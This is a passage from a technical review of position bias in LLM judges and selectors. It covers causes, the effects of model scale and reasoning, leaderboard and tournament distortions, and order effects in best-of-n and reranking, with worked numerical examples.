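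The raw counts are consistent with the estimates. Haiku's verdict changed with the order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second both times, and in one it picked whichever came first both times. DeepSeek's verdict changed in only 142 comparisons. It picked the second summary both times in 68 of them and the first both times in 38. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek as effectively indifferent to position because their range of plausible values for β includes zero. But a judge with no lean would produce a split at least as uneven as 68 to 38 only about once in 200 times, so a small lean toward the second slot seems likely.

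Yet on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found an ordinary flip rate of 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and a reported bias of just 0.041. Testing the model there would not have revealed how it behaves on summaries. The results may differ because the summaries were closer in quality than the chatbot answers. The prompt may also matter, since Zhang and colleagues allowed the judge to output only a single letter, without reasoning first. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

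All three of these judges favor the answer shown second, as did GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith gave them pairs of chatbot responses. Most of the models in Mazur's benchmark favored the first. An evaluator who corrects for an assumed preference for the first answer could therefore make the results worse. Evaluators need to measure the preference for the judge, prompt and kind of answers they are using. Having several judges vote won't necessarily cancel it either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that opposite preferences offset each other in a panel, but their own three judges all favor the same position.

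### Causes inside the model

Position bias comes partly from how language models process text. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a mechanism called attention to interpret each token in the context of others. In most chatbots, attention is causal, which means that a token can draw only on the ones before it. The model therefore processes the first answer without access to the second, but can draw on the first when processing the second. Swapping the answers changes the computation for both, so the design doesn't guarantee the same verdict.

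However, causal attention alone doesn't determine which position a judge favors. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* (Yu, Han and Park, 2026) reviews the theoretical work on this. One result proves that causal attention favors earlier tokens, and that this effect grows as a model gets more layers. Another finds that rotary position encoding, a common way of representing token positions, favors nearby tokens. A judge writes its verdict at the end of the prompt, so the second answer is the nearer one. The two mechanisms therefore favor opposite answers, and the balance between them could easily differ between models.

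A second possible explanation is that models use long contexts unevenly. Researchers found some years ago that models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested whether the effect persists by giving models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and moving that document around. The gap between the best and worst placement averaged 8.0 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2. The effect probably explains little of the bias in pairwise judging, because neither of two answers is in the middle and prompt length hardly affected the judges in the study by Shi and colleagues. It could matter more when a judge reads a long list of answers.

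The best experimental evidence on causes concerns training data and comes from dense retrievers rather than judges. A dense retriever is a search model that turns the question and each document into separate lists of numbers, then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the question's. Many retrievers do worse when the relevant passage comes late in a document. Yu and colleagues investigated whether the models' design or their training was responsible.

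They took articles from Wikipedia, divided each into a beginning, a middle and an end, and had a language model write questions that only one of the three parts could answer. They kept a question only if three other models all clearly matched it to the intended part. Then they trained eight models on four versions of the data. In three versions, the answer was always in the same part of the document. In the fourth, the answers were split evenly among the three parts. They matched the versions for document length and size, with about 41,000 examples in each.

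All eight models did best with early passages after training on answers at the beginning of documents, and with late passages after training on answers at the end. Before this training, the models with causal attention had favored the end of documents, and training on early answers reversed this bias. Balanced data reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. For ModernBERT-large, the worst position scored 35% below the best after training on early answers, but only 8% below after balanced training.

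Yu and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut. If the answer always comes early, its position is a useful clue, and training rewards a model for using any clue that works. The original design still had an effect in some models, which kept traces of their initial preference for a position.

The same logic applies to judges, although a retriever isn't a judge and a place inside one document isn't the same as a slot in a comparison. If the better answer is in slot A more often than not in a judge's training examples, slot A predicts the better answer, and the judge can learn to favor it. This could explain why judges from different developers favor different positions, or why one judge's preference differs between summaries and chat. It remains a conjecture for commercial judges, because outsiders can't inspect their training data.

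Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Li and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option from A to D. When asked for a direct answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 varied by 1.6 percentage points across the four positions. With five worked examples from a standard collection added to the prompt, the gap grew to 10.1 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points. Li and colleagues note that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed, so an evaluator who puts sample verdicts into a judge's prompt should check how often each slot wins.

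Order can also matter when a judge scores one answer at a time. The prompt still lists the possible scores, perhaps from 1 to 5, and the rubric's criteria, perhaps accuracy before tone. The scores resemble the options in a multiple-choice question, so a model might favor one partly because of its place in the list. The order of criteria could work more like a sequence effect, since a judge that has just written a low score for accuracy has that score in its context when it scores tone. Norman and colleagues used one template throughout, so their results can't show either effect, and they warn that a rubric's design may change a judge's biases. A direct test would reverse the list of scores or shuffle the criteria while keeping the answer the same.

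### Do scale and reasoning reduce it?

More capable judges flip less on most benchmarks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer follows the instructions better. The flip rate fell from 32% for Qwen3-1.7B to between 12% and 15% for the much larger MiniMax models, and across the eight judges it correlated with accuracy at −0.957.

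That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because flips directly lower a judge's accuracy. A judge that flips on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so at a flip rate of 32%, accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed 84%. The two measures would therefore be correlated to some extent even if capability had no separate influence on position bias.

Li and colleagues cover a wider range of model sizes, from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, and conclude that scale substantially reduces position bias. In their multiple-choice test, most of the improvement came between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. The gap between the best and worst position, averaged over four ways of prompting, fell from 20.7 points to 5.4. It did not decline steadily after that, measuring 6.6 points for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 4.6 for DeepSeek-V4 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2.

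Language also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, even when prompted to reason step by step. Norman and colleagues tested only in English, so their low flip rates may not hold in other languages.

Questions that have a right answer can also hide position bias. A model that knows the answer will pick it wherever it appears, so a strong model on an easy test shows almost no position bias, however strong its underlying preference for a position. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, addresses this with a tool that runs every possible order of the options for each question.

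A more capable model sees larger differences in quality between answers, so position bias decides fewer of its verdicts. Its flip rate drops even if the bias is just as strong. That advantage disappears when the answers are nearly identical, and Mazur's high flip rates on such pairs come from large developers' models. This suggests that scale has improved judges' ability to tell answers apart more than it has reduced their position bias when they can't.

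The evidence on reasoning is just as mixed. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the position gap of Qwen3-235B from 12.1 points to 2.7, and that of DeepSeek-V4 from 8.1 to 1.5. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6, and when the prompt also contained worked examples, reasoning raised it from 2.2 to 8.1. Li and colleagues call models with a long built-in reasoning phase nearly immune to position bias, but their multiple-choice evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with.

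The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker for judging. In the study by Shi and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, picked the same winner in both orders on 76% of the MT-Bench pairs, the same share as GPT-4o, which doesn't have a reasoning phase. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort had the worst result in Mazur's benchmark. Reasoning may help when there is an error to find or a fact to recall, but do little when the choice between two similar stories is a matter of taste.

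The study of 21 judges can't show how reasoning affects position bias, because Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off, or nearly off, wherever they could. This also limits what can be learned from their prediction that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all have a bias below 0.05 because they are built to reason. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were still allowed 128 thinking tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got none. The reported bias was 0.002 for 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for 2.5 Flash, and either model size or those few tokens could explain the difference. Running the same judge on the same close pairs with and without reasoning would separate the effect of reasoning from that of model size.

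## When does order change a model ranking?

A judge can strongly favor one slot and still rank models correctly, as long as every model appears in that slot equally often. The ranking becomes less accurate when some models appear in the favored slot more often than others. Even with balanced slots, the ranking can depend on the order of the matches or the tournament format.

### A slot term in the Bradley–Terry formula

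To account for position, we can add a term b for the first slot to the Bradley–Terry formula:

logit P(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + b, when i appears first.

The logit is the log-odds, so the probability that i is preferred when it appears first is σ(s_i − s_j + b). When j appears first, b changes sign. A positive b favors the first response (primacy), and a negative b favors the second (recency).

Suppose two models are equally good and b = 0.5. Whichever appears first wins 62% of the time. If the order is random, each model still wins about half of its comparisons. But if one model always appears first (one-sided display), the plain formula converts its 62% win rate into a higher quality score. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so a b of 0.5 gives that model a false lead of about 87 points. Collecting more votes narrows the confidence interval around this lead but doesn't remove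 it.

A partial imbalance has a proportionally smaller effect. A model that appears first in a share f of its comparisons with models of similar strength gains roughly (2f − 1)b. With f = 60% and b = 0.5, that is about 17 Elo points.

### Comparing every model with one baseline

Many benchmarks save money by comparing each model with a fixed baseline instead of with every other model. One of them is AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4-Turbo as its baseline. Suppose such a benchmark always puts the baseline first, and b is again 0.5:

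| Challenger | True lead over the baseline | True win rate | Win rate with the baseline always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 69% | 57% |
| Q | 0.3 | 57% | 45% |
| R | −0.2 | 45% | 33% |

Each challenger loses 0.5, or 87 Elo points, so P, Q and R stay in the right order, and someone choosing among them would still choose correctly. But Q appears worse than the baseline when it is actually better, so someone deciding whether to replace the baseline with Q would make the wrong choice.

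The challengers' ranking doesn't change in this example because each has a single lead that applies to every prompt. Real models do better on some prompts than on others, and the slot mostly affects the outcome when the two responses are close. One challenger might be slightly better than the baseline on every prompt (a lead of 0.3) and win 57% of the time. Another might be far better on half of the prompts (a lead of 4) and clearly worse on the rest (a lead of −2), and win 55%. With the baseline always first, their win rates become 45% and 52%, so their ranking reverses even though b and the display are the same for both.

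Order distorts a ranking more when position depends on the model. If X always appears before the baseline and Y always appears after it, X gains 0.5 in log-odds and Y loses 0.5. X will then rank ahead unless Y is better by more than 1, or 174 Elo points.

Presentation order can change a ranking by accident. A simple program might go down an alphabetical list, compare each model with all those below it, and always show the upper one first. With four equally good models and b = 0.5, a Bradley–Terry fit would rank them in alphabetical order, with about 130 Elo points between the top and bottom.

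### Human and AI video edits in MEDit-Bench

Presentation order had a large effect in *MEDit-Bench*, a video-editing benchmark (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026). AI models cut long videos down to short ones that convey a given message, such as "The revenge of the white rabbit". An LLM judge then compared Gemini-3-pro's edits with professional editors' cuts of the same footage. The human edit won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, for an average of 37.9%.

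In the formula's terms, the two win rates correspond to log-odds of 0.22 and −1.37. Averaging them cancels b and gives the AI edits a lead of 0.57, or about 100 Elo points. Half the difference between them gives b = 0.80, or about 139 points. These estimates are approximate because they treat all the pairs as equally close. Because b is larger than the quality gap the judge perceives, whichever edit comes first wins most of the time. Always showing the human edit first would have put the professionals slightly ahead, while always showing the AI edit first would have given the AI almost 80% of the wins.

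Averaging the two orders removes most of the effect of position, but the judge can still be wrong. In a study by Ogata and colleagues, people chose the human edit over the AI edit 56.7% of the time. The protocol describes the human edit as Video A and the AI edit as Video B, with no mention of shuffling. If that assignment was fixed, a modest lean toward Video A (b = 0.27) would produce 56.7% even if the edits were equally good. The viewers also scored the human edits higher on all five aspects they rated, including the order of the shots, but the same display could have influenced those scores.

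Gemini-3-pro's 72.8% win rate against human editors in the benchmark's main results is hard to reconcile with the other published figures. It supposedly counts only pairs that Gemini-3-pro won in both orders, but the model's edits won just 44.4% of comparisons when they came second, so they can't have won more than 44.4% of pairs in both orders. The paper names three different Gemini models as the judge in different places, so the figures may come from different judges. The 55.6% and 20.2% are a useful example of a large slot effect, but the 72.8% is not a reliable measure of how good the AI edits are.

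### The sequence of matches

Elo ratings depend on the order of matches because each new result weakens the effect of earlier ones. With K = 32 and two models of similar strength, each new match between them shrinks the effect of every earlier result on their rating gap by about 9%, so less than a tenth of that effect remains after 25 more matches. The final gap therefore depends mostly on the last few dozen matches, even if thousands came before them.

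The Elo rating gap between two equally good models fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 75 points. A model that wins 55% of its matches should lead by only 35 points, so an unlucky run at the end can easily put it in second place. Lowering K to 4 would reduce the standard deviation to about 26 points, but the ratings would then take hundreds of matches to settle.

In 2023, Boubdir and colleagues recommended shuffling the results at least 100 times and averaging the ratings. They tested this on both human and simulated votes. Two versions of the Dolly model split their votes 51 to 49. Their ratings were volatile in a single ordering but steadier after averaging, provided K was fairly small. For two Flan models with a 64 to 36 split, the ratings were consistent across the settings.

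Averaging Elo ratings over different match orders doesn't always produce the correct ranking. In one simulation, model A had a 75% chance of beating B, B had a 51% chance of beating C, and A never played C. After averaging over 100 shuffles of the match order, C still ranked above B with K = 1, but all three models were in the right order with K = 16.

A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't require shuffling the votes, because it uses them all at once. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a fit on votes from researchers who compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature.

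Timing can still affect a Bradley–Terry ranking by determining which models are matched against each other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had silently retired 205 of its 243 public models, and showed that such removals can violate the assumptions behind the scores. A model retired early is never matched against models added later, and reshuffling the recorded votes can't add those matches, so comparing the models depends on opponents they have in common.

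### Knockouts and round robins

Suppose a developer has eight research ideas and asks an LLM judge to find the best one by comparing two at a time. A knockout bracket needs seven comparisons, because each one eliminates an idea. A round robin, which compares every idea with every other, needs 28.

Suppose the judge recognizes the best idea except on 10% of pairs, where it picks whichever idea comes first. That is about the average flip rate that Norman and colleagues measured on MT-Bench. If the order is random, the best idea will come second in half of those pairs and so lose 5% of its comparisons. It has to win three rounds in a row to win the bracket, so position bias has about a 14% chance of eliminating it. With 64 ideas and six rounds, the chance rises to 26%.

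In the round robin, the best of eight ideas would lose an average of 0.35 comparisons out of seven. A loss there matters less than in a bracket. If the judge gets everything else right, a single loss to any idea except the runner-up leaves the best idea tied with the runner-up, which it has beaten. The judge is most likely to get the comparison with the runner-up wrong, since judges flip most often on close pairs. In a bracket, close pairs tend to meet in the later rounds.

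Brackets are especially vulnerable to order effects when an idea's position in the bracket determines whether it appears first or second. Suppose one idea has a lead of 1 over seven equally good rivals, the advantage of appearing first (b) is 0.5, and the idea from the upper part of the bracket always appears first. The best idea would win the bracket 55% of the time from the top line, where it would appear first in every round, but only 24% of the time from the bottom line, where it would always appear second. With random order, it would win 37% of the time.

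In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) take a middle course between the two formats. They place a new model on a leaderboard by matching it against opponents near its current estimated level. On a leaderboard of 20 models, this takes about five opponents instead of 19. A loss changes the model's estimated level and therefore its next opponent, but does not eliminate it. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as those from a full round robin did.

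### Can position bias create cycles?

Sometimes a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts. Position bias alone can produce such a cycle. For example, a judge that always picks the answer shown first will produce one if A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A.

If the order is random for each pair, two of the eight possible arrangements are circular, so this judge would produce cycles in 25% of triples, the same rate as a judge that tossed a coin. Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels b and leaves only the differences between the scores, which can't form a cycle. Under this model, any remaining cycles must come from something other than a constant slot effect.

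Xu and colleagues looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old models, as judges. They averaged each verdict over the two orders, but GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models still formed cycles on 4% to 8% of the instructions, most often when the models were similar in ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 21% to 23%, not much better than random choices would.

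The team then compared instructions where swapping the answer order changed none of the three preferences with those where it changed at least one. Cycles were much more common in the second group. Position bias may not have caused all of the difference, because preferences change most often when answers are close, and close answers are more likely to form cycles for other reasons. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles when swapping changed none of its preferences, so position bias can't be the only cause of cycles. Another cause might be that the judge's criteria change from pair to pair. For example, it might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for detail.

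Changes to the procedure support this. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than showing each pair once in a random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it produced slightly more cycles, perhaps because the averaged preferences were often so close to 50% that tiny differences decided the winner. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, which suggests that position bias is not their main cause.

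Cycles on individual instructions rarely affected the overall ranking. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates among 20 models when they averaged over both orders, and only a few when they used a single random order. Human votes also show little sign of cycles between models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that allowing for cycles in a statistical model hardly improved its predictions of held-out votes.

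Smaller inconsistencies can still change the ranks. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, its own answers tied with GPT-4o's overall, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time too, but it won 72%. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank across all baselines. These comparisons already averaged over both presentation orders, so the choice of baseline can affect ranks even when order is balanced. Replacing the single baseline with a round robin and a Bradley–Terry fit raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

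### How leaderboards handle slots

SciArena publishes its vote totals by slot, so readers can check them for a lean toward either slot. By January 2026, answer A had won 9,107 votes and answer B 9,392, with 1,746 ties and 587 votes that both answers were bad. The first slot therefore won 49.2% of the decided votes. If the sides were assigned at random, b would be about −0.03, or 5 Elo points in favor of the second slot. Voters with no lean would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time, and more often if votes by the same researcher tend to go the same way. This is weak evidence of a very small bias.

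Zhao and colleagues write that the platform picks the two models at random, but in their main description of it they do not explain how it assigns them to sides. With a lean this small, the assignment matters little. A 5-point shift could in principle swap Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which were 3.9 points apart in second and third place. But each had only about 350 battles, and chance alone would typically move their ratings by nearly 20 points. In Copilot Arena, by contrast, b was about 1.8, which would have given a model that always appeared on top an advantage of more than 300 points.

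SciArena also balances the data it uses to test LLM judges. For each of four disciplines, it includes 250 pairs where people preferred answer A and 250 where they preferred B. A judge that always answers "A" therefore scores 50%.

Ranking formulas often leave out position. SciArena's fit records which model came first, but only to keep track of which model the vote favored. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare language models that AI agents had trained, and fitted the ratings the way Arena's leaderboard does. Their formula identifies the answer on the left and corrects for length, headers, lists and bold text, but has no term for position. This is reasonable if the sides are random, because a model's tendency to write long answers is present in every battle, while its position varies.

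Benchmarks with a fixed baseline can run every comparison in both orders so that the baseline doesn't always appear in the same position. Huang and colleagues did this for Arena-Hard v2, following the benchmark's official implementation, and Xu and colleagues did it for their AlpacaEval comparisons. Running both orders matters most when deciding whether a model is better than the baseline, as the calculation with Q shows.

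A small systematic bias can matter when two models are close. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, showed that reversing three carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed the top model in an Arena dataset, while changing votes at random barely affected the overall ranking.

The researchers chose those three votes for their influence, so the result doesn't show that position bias has ever changed Arena's leader. But if each model always appears on the same side, every vote that position decides goes to the same model, so the effects add up instead of largely canceling out as random changes do.

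## Does candidate order change which answer best-of-n selects?

In best-of-n, a model writes n candidate answers to one prompt and a selector keeps the one it prefers. Candidate order can change the pick whenever the selector reads several candidates together, and sometimes even when it scores them one at a time. Order mostly decides between candidates that the selector can barely tell apart, so a changed pick isn't necessarily a worse answer. But the user gets only one answer, so the effect of an unlucky order isn't averaged out as it would be on a leaderboard covering thousands of prompts.

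### Where order enters each kind of selector

The simplest selector scores each candidate alone and keeps the one with the highest score, so order can matter only when candidates tie for the top score. Such ties are common. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores. Answers to the same prompt tied in 67% of pairwise comparisons, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score.

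Landesberg broke these ties at random, but a lot of ordinary code doesn't. Python's max and NumPy's argmax both return the first of several equal maxima. If two of four candidates tie at the top and the order is random, this rule picks slot 1 half the time, slot 2 a third, slot 3 a sixth, and slot 4 never. If all four tie, it always picks slot 1.

Breaking ties by keeping the first candidate is as good as choosing at random when the candidates are independent samples from one model, because their order then has nothing to do with quality. Landesberg's candidates came from different sources, including Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. If a program listed such candidates in the same order for every prompt, the tie-break would always favor the same source, much as always showing one model on the same side can skew a leaderboard.

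Candidates can also be ordered by when they finish. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes an early-stopping rule that returns the first candidate to finish and pass a basic validity check. The rule saves computation but favors candidates that finish quickly, which are probably the shorter ones.

Selectors that compare candidates two at a time inherit the position bias of pairwise judging. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had flip rates between 24% and 53% when they had to name a winner. To counter this bias, the selector in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) compares each pair in both orders and chooses at random if the verdicts disagree. In a knockout bracket, seeding is another source of order effects. When no candidate beats all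 the others, the seeding can decide the winner even if the result of every match is fixed. *The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (2026) studies this problem mathematically.

A listwise selector reads all the candidates in one prompt and either picks the best one or ranks them all. Eight candidates can appear in 40,320 different orders, so it is impractical to show the selector every order, as one can with a pair. Some programs process long lists in overlapping windows, so the starting order determines which candidates the selector sees together. The selector may also leave some candidates out of its ranking. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) notes that a common fix is to append them in their original order, which carries the input order into the result.

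### Eight database queries in shuffled order

The most detailed test of listwise selection comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in plain language into a database query. In *Replacing Training with Memory*, Jeong, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had a model write several queries for each question, ran them all, and showed the queries and their results to a selector, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which ranked the queries. The system kept the top one. With 32 candidates from one of the query-writing models, the listwise selector needed about 6 calls per question on the main benchmark, compared with about 185 for a pairwise selector.

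To measure the effect of order, the team gave the selector the same eight candidates in two different orders and counted how often it picked the same query both times. They call this rate "consistency".

| Method | Same query both times | Same query both times, and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.58% | 8.67% |
| Listwise selection | 18.98% | 11.46% |
| With global permutation | 23.04% | 14.18% |
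| With group-based permutation | 29.04% | 19.18% |
| With group-based permutation and a tie-break | 33.17% | 22.63% |

Global permutation shuffles all eight candidates several times, has the selector rank them after each shuffle, and keeps the candidate with the best average rank. Group-based permutation first groups the candidate queries by the result they returned. It puts larger groups first, on the assumption that a result many queries agree on is more likely to be right. It then shuffles only within each group and again averages the ranks. If the top two average ranks are too close, the tie-break has a separate model score only those two candidates and picks the one with the higher score.

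The low consistency of 19% is based on which query was selected, not which result it returned. The eight queries returned only about two different results on average. A selector that always chose the right result, but picked at random among six queries that returned it, would have a consistency of 17%. Some of the inconsistency is therefore harmless, since the user would see the same result either way.

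We also can't tell from a score near 12.5% why the selector is inconsistent. A selector that always picked slot 1 would choose the same query from two random orders one time in eight, and so would one that picked at random. As with pairs, we would need the share of picks that went to each slot to distinguish position bias from noise.

A selection method can be consistent without being accurate. Sorting the queries alphabetically and keeping the first would give 100% consistency. Group-based permutation gains some of its consistency in a similar way, because it re-sorts the candidates before the selector processes them. A selector with a strong bias toward early positions would then tend to favor the largest group whatever the starting order. Favoring the largest group works fairly well on this benchmark, where taking the most common result gave 70% to 71% accuracy, but it doesn't mean the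 selector has become less biased.

Shuffling the candidates made the choice of query more repeatable but had little effect on accuracy. Averaged over candidates from two query writers, the full method was right on 72.4% of questions, compared with 72.1% without the permutation step. For one of the writers, Jeong and colleagues also tested group-based permutation without the tie-break. It scored 72.23%, the same as reading the list once, so the entire gain for that writer came from the tie-break.

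The table also shows that when random choice landed on the same query twice, that query was correct 69% of the time, compared with only 60% for plain listwise selection. This gap may reflect question difficulty rather than a selector that is worse than chance. If all eight queries return the same result, the question is probably easy, but the selector has little basis for picking the same query twice. It may therefore repeat its choice mainly on questions where the candidates differ, which are harder. Either way, consistency and accuracy need separate columns, and *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports both, along with a measure that combines them.

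### Strong and weak effects in longer lists

Judges that rank a whole list don't always favor the first text shown. In preliminary tests for *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked a judge to rank five texts written to show increasing amounts of a quality such as humor. They shuffled the texts, so if order had no effect, the first one shown would rank last about 20% of the time. With Qwen 72B as the judge, it ranked last 72.5% of the time in one humor test but only 4% in another. With Llama 70B, the share ranged from 13% to 39%. The team abandoned whole-list ranking and instead compared the texts in pairs, showing each pair in both orders.

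The judges ranked the first text last, but it isn't clear that they disliked it. They wrote their rankings from weakest to strongest, so they may simply have started with the first text they were shown. Asking them to list the strongest text first would separate the two explanations.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found a much weaker effect. GPT-5.2 ranked responses from five models from best to worst, and the team reshuffled the responses for every call. Across 15,000 rankings, each slot held the winner between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time. With that many rankings, a two-point deviation from an even 20% is too large to be chance, but it is small. The judge ranked each set of responses five times and mostly picked the same winner despite the reshuffling, so order can't have decided many of these rankings.

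By contrast, *When the Judge Acts* (2026) found a strong order effect when a Qwen model that can read images picked one picture out of four. Every picture appeared once in every slot, yet the model picked the first slot 52.5% of the time and the last only 12.8%. The bias remained when the model named only its choice instead of ranking the pictures, and when two-character codes replaced the letter labels. The model still had some ability to recognize better pictures. When it named only its choice, its advantage over random choice was more than twice as large on prompts where it picked the same picture in every order than across all prompts.

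The best evidence on what makes order effects strong or weak comes from *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that choose from a list in a single step, without writing out any reasoning. When Qwen3-8B sorted bank customers' requests and newsgroup posts into categories, shuffling the options changed its answer on about 5% of questions with two options and 17% to 19% of questions with twenty.

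The team then had the model rate each option alone, which measures its certainty independently of order. With twenty options, shuffling changed 7% of the answers when the model was almost certain and more than a third when it was least certain. In at least 90% of the changes, the answer before or after the shuffle was among the model's three top-rated options. Longer lists therefore seem to increase the effect largely because they leave the model uncertain more often.

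A model's sensitivity to order can also depend on the kind of question. GPT-6 Luna changed 6% of its answers on the banking requests but 28% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The options in these tests were short labels and exam answers, not full chatbot responses, so the percentages don't carry over directly to best-of-n. But the pattern matches pairwise comparisons, where judges change their pick most often when the two answers are close in quality.

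Uncertainty may not fully explain order effects in longer lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked options closer to the front as the list grew, regardless of where the right answer was. Reversing the options' numbering did not change this trend, so the models were responding to position in the list rather than to low numbers.

Order had little effect on GPT-5.2, whose repeated rankings mostly agreed. This fits the idea that order matters less when a judge sees clear differences. The Qwen and Llama judges may have seen less difference between the humorous texts, or they may be weaker judges. Nobody has given all of these judges the same lists, so we can't tell whether the judges or the texts explain the different results.

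### Search results and recommendations

Search engines and online shops face a closely related problem. A fast system retrieves a list of documents or products, and a language model called a reranker puts them in a better order. The input order often contains useful information. *ResRank* (2026), a document reranker, did best with the first system's order, which tends to put relevant documents near the front. Reversing that order lowered the reranker's average score across a set of search benchmarks by more than 6 points.

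A reranker's preference for early slots can improve its results when the first system ranks the candidates well, but it becomes a weakness when that system makes a mistake or someone else decides the order.

Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, studied the second possibility in recommendations of films, books and fashion. They found that reordering the input list could lift an irrelevant item into the model's top five. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to order. A reranker designed to ignore input order, based on the one in *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), was almost unaffected. Scoring each item separately also removed the problem, but it produced worse rankings because the model could no longer compare the items.

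Whoever controls the order of the candidates can influence which one is selected. In ordinary best-of-n, the developer's program usually sets the order, so there is less opportunity for deliberate manipulation. The risk is greater when outsiders supply the list, or when an AI agent chooses among tools or products in the order a web page lists them.

*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that giving every input slot an equal share of top places doesn't by itself make a reranker's rankings agree across different input orders.

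### Selectors for mathematics

Best-of-n is especially useful in mathematics, where a model may solve a hard problem in only some of its attempts. *GenSelect*, by Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), has a reasoning model read summaries of up to 16 solutions and pick the best one. Larger pools go through a knockout. With 64 solutions, the model picks a winner from each of four lists of 16, then chooses among the four winners. On 256 competition problems, the model QwQ-32B reached 72.1% accuracy when selecting among its own solutions. Taking the most common answer gave 68.4%, and a perfect selector would have reached 85.2%.

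Repeating the selection eight times and taking a majority vote raised the result to 73.4%. In another experiment, the team repeated the selection 32 times with the solutions in random order. But the model's output also varied randomly from run to run, so voting over these runs reduces the influence of both order and random variation, and we can't determine from the results how much each contributed.

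Accuracy hardly changed with list length. It was 72.1% for lists of 2, 72.6% for lists of 4, 72.3% for lists of 8 and 72.1% for lists of 16. A much stronger slot effect in long lists might have lowered accuracy at 16, but having fewer rounds in which to lose a correct solution could have offset it. Choosing among 64 solutions takes six rounds with lists of 2 and only two rounds with lists of 16.

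The 2026 successor, *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trains a much smaller model to select by rewarding it for picking a correct solution. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 65% on problems from a 2024 competition. They averaged the results over eight runs but, like the original team, didn't report how accuracy changes when the same candidates appear in a different order. They could easily test this by including one correct solution in each list and moving it from slot to slot while keeping everything else the same.

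Some selectors don't shuffle the candidates. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles that runs its judge three times with the candidates in the same order, and lists this as a limitation. As with pairs, agreement between such runs can't reveal position bias.

### What a changed pick costs

A simple example shows why picks can change often while quality hardly moves. Suppose a selector judges quality perfectly on a scale from 0 to 1, except that it adds 0.05 to whichever of eight candidates appears first. If the best candidate leads by more than 0.05, order never matters. Otherwise, the best candidate loses whenever one of its close rivals lands in the first slot:

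| Candidates within 0.05 of the best, including the best | Best candidate loses | Two random orders give different picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 41% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

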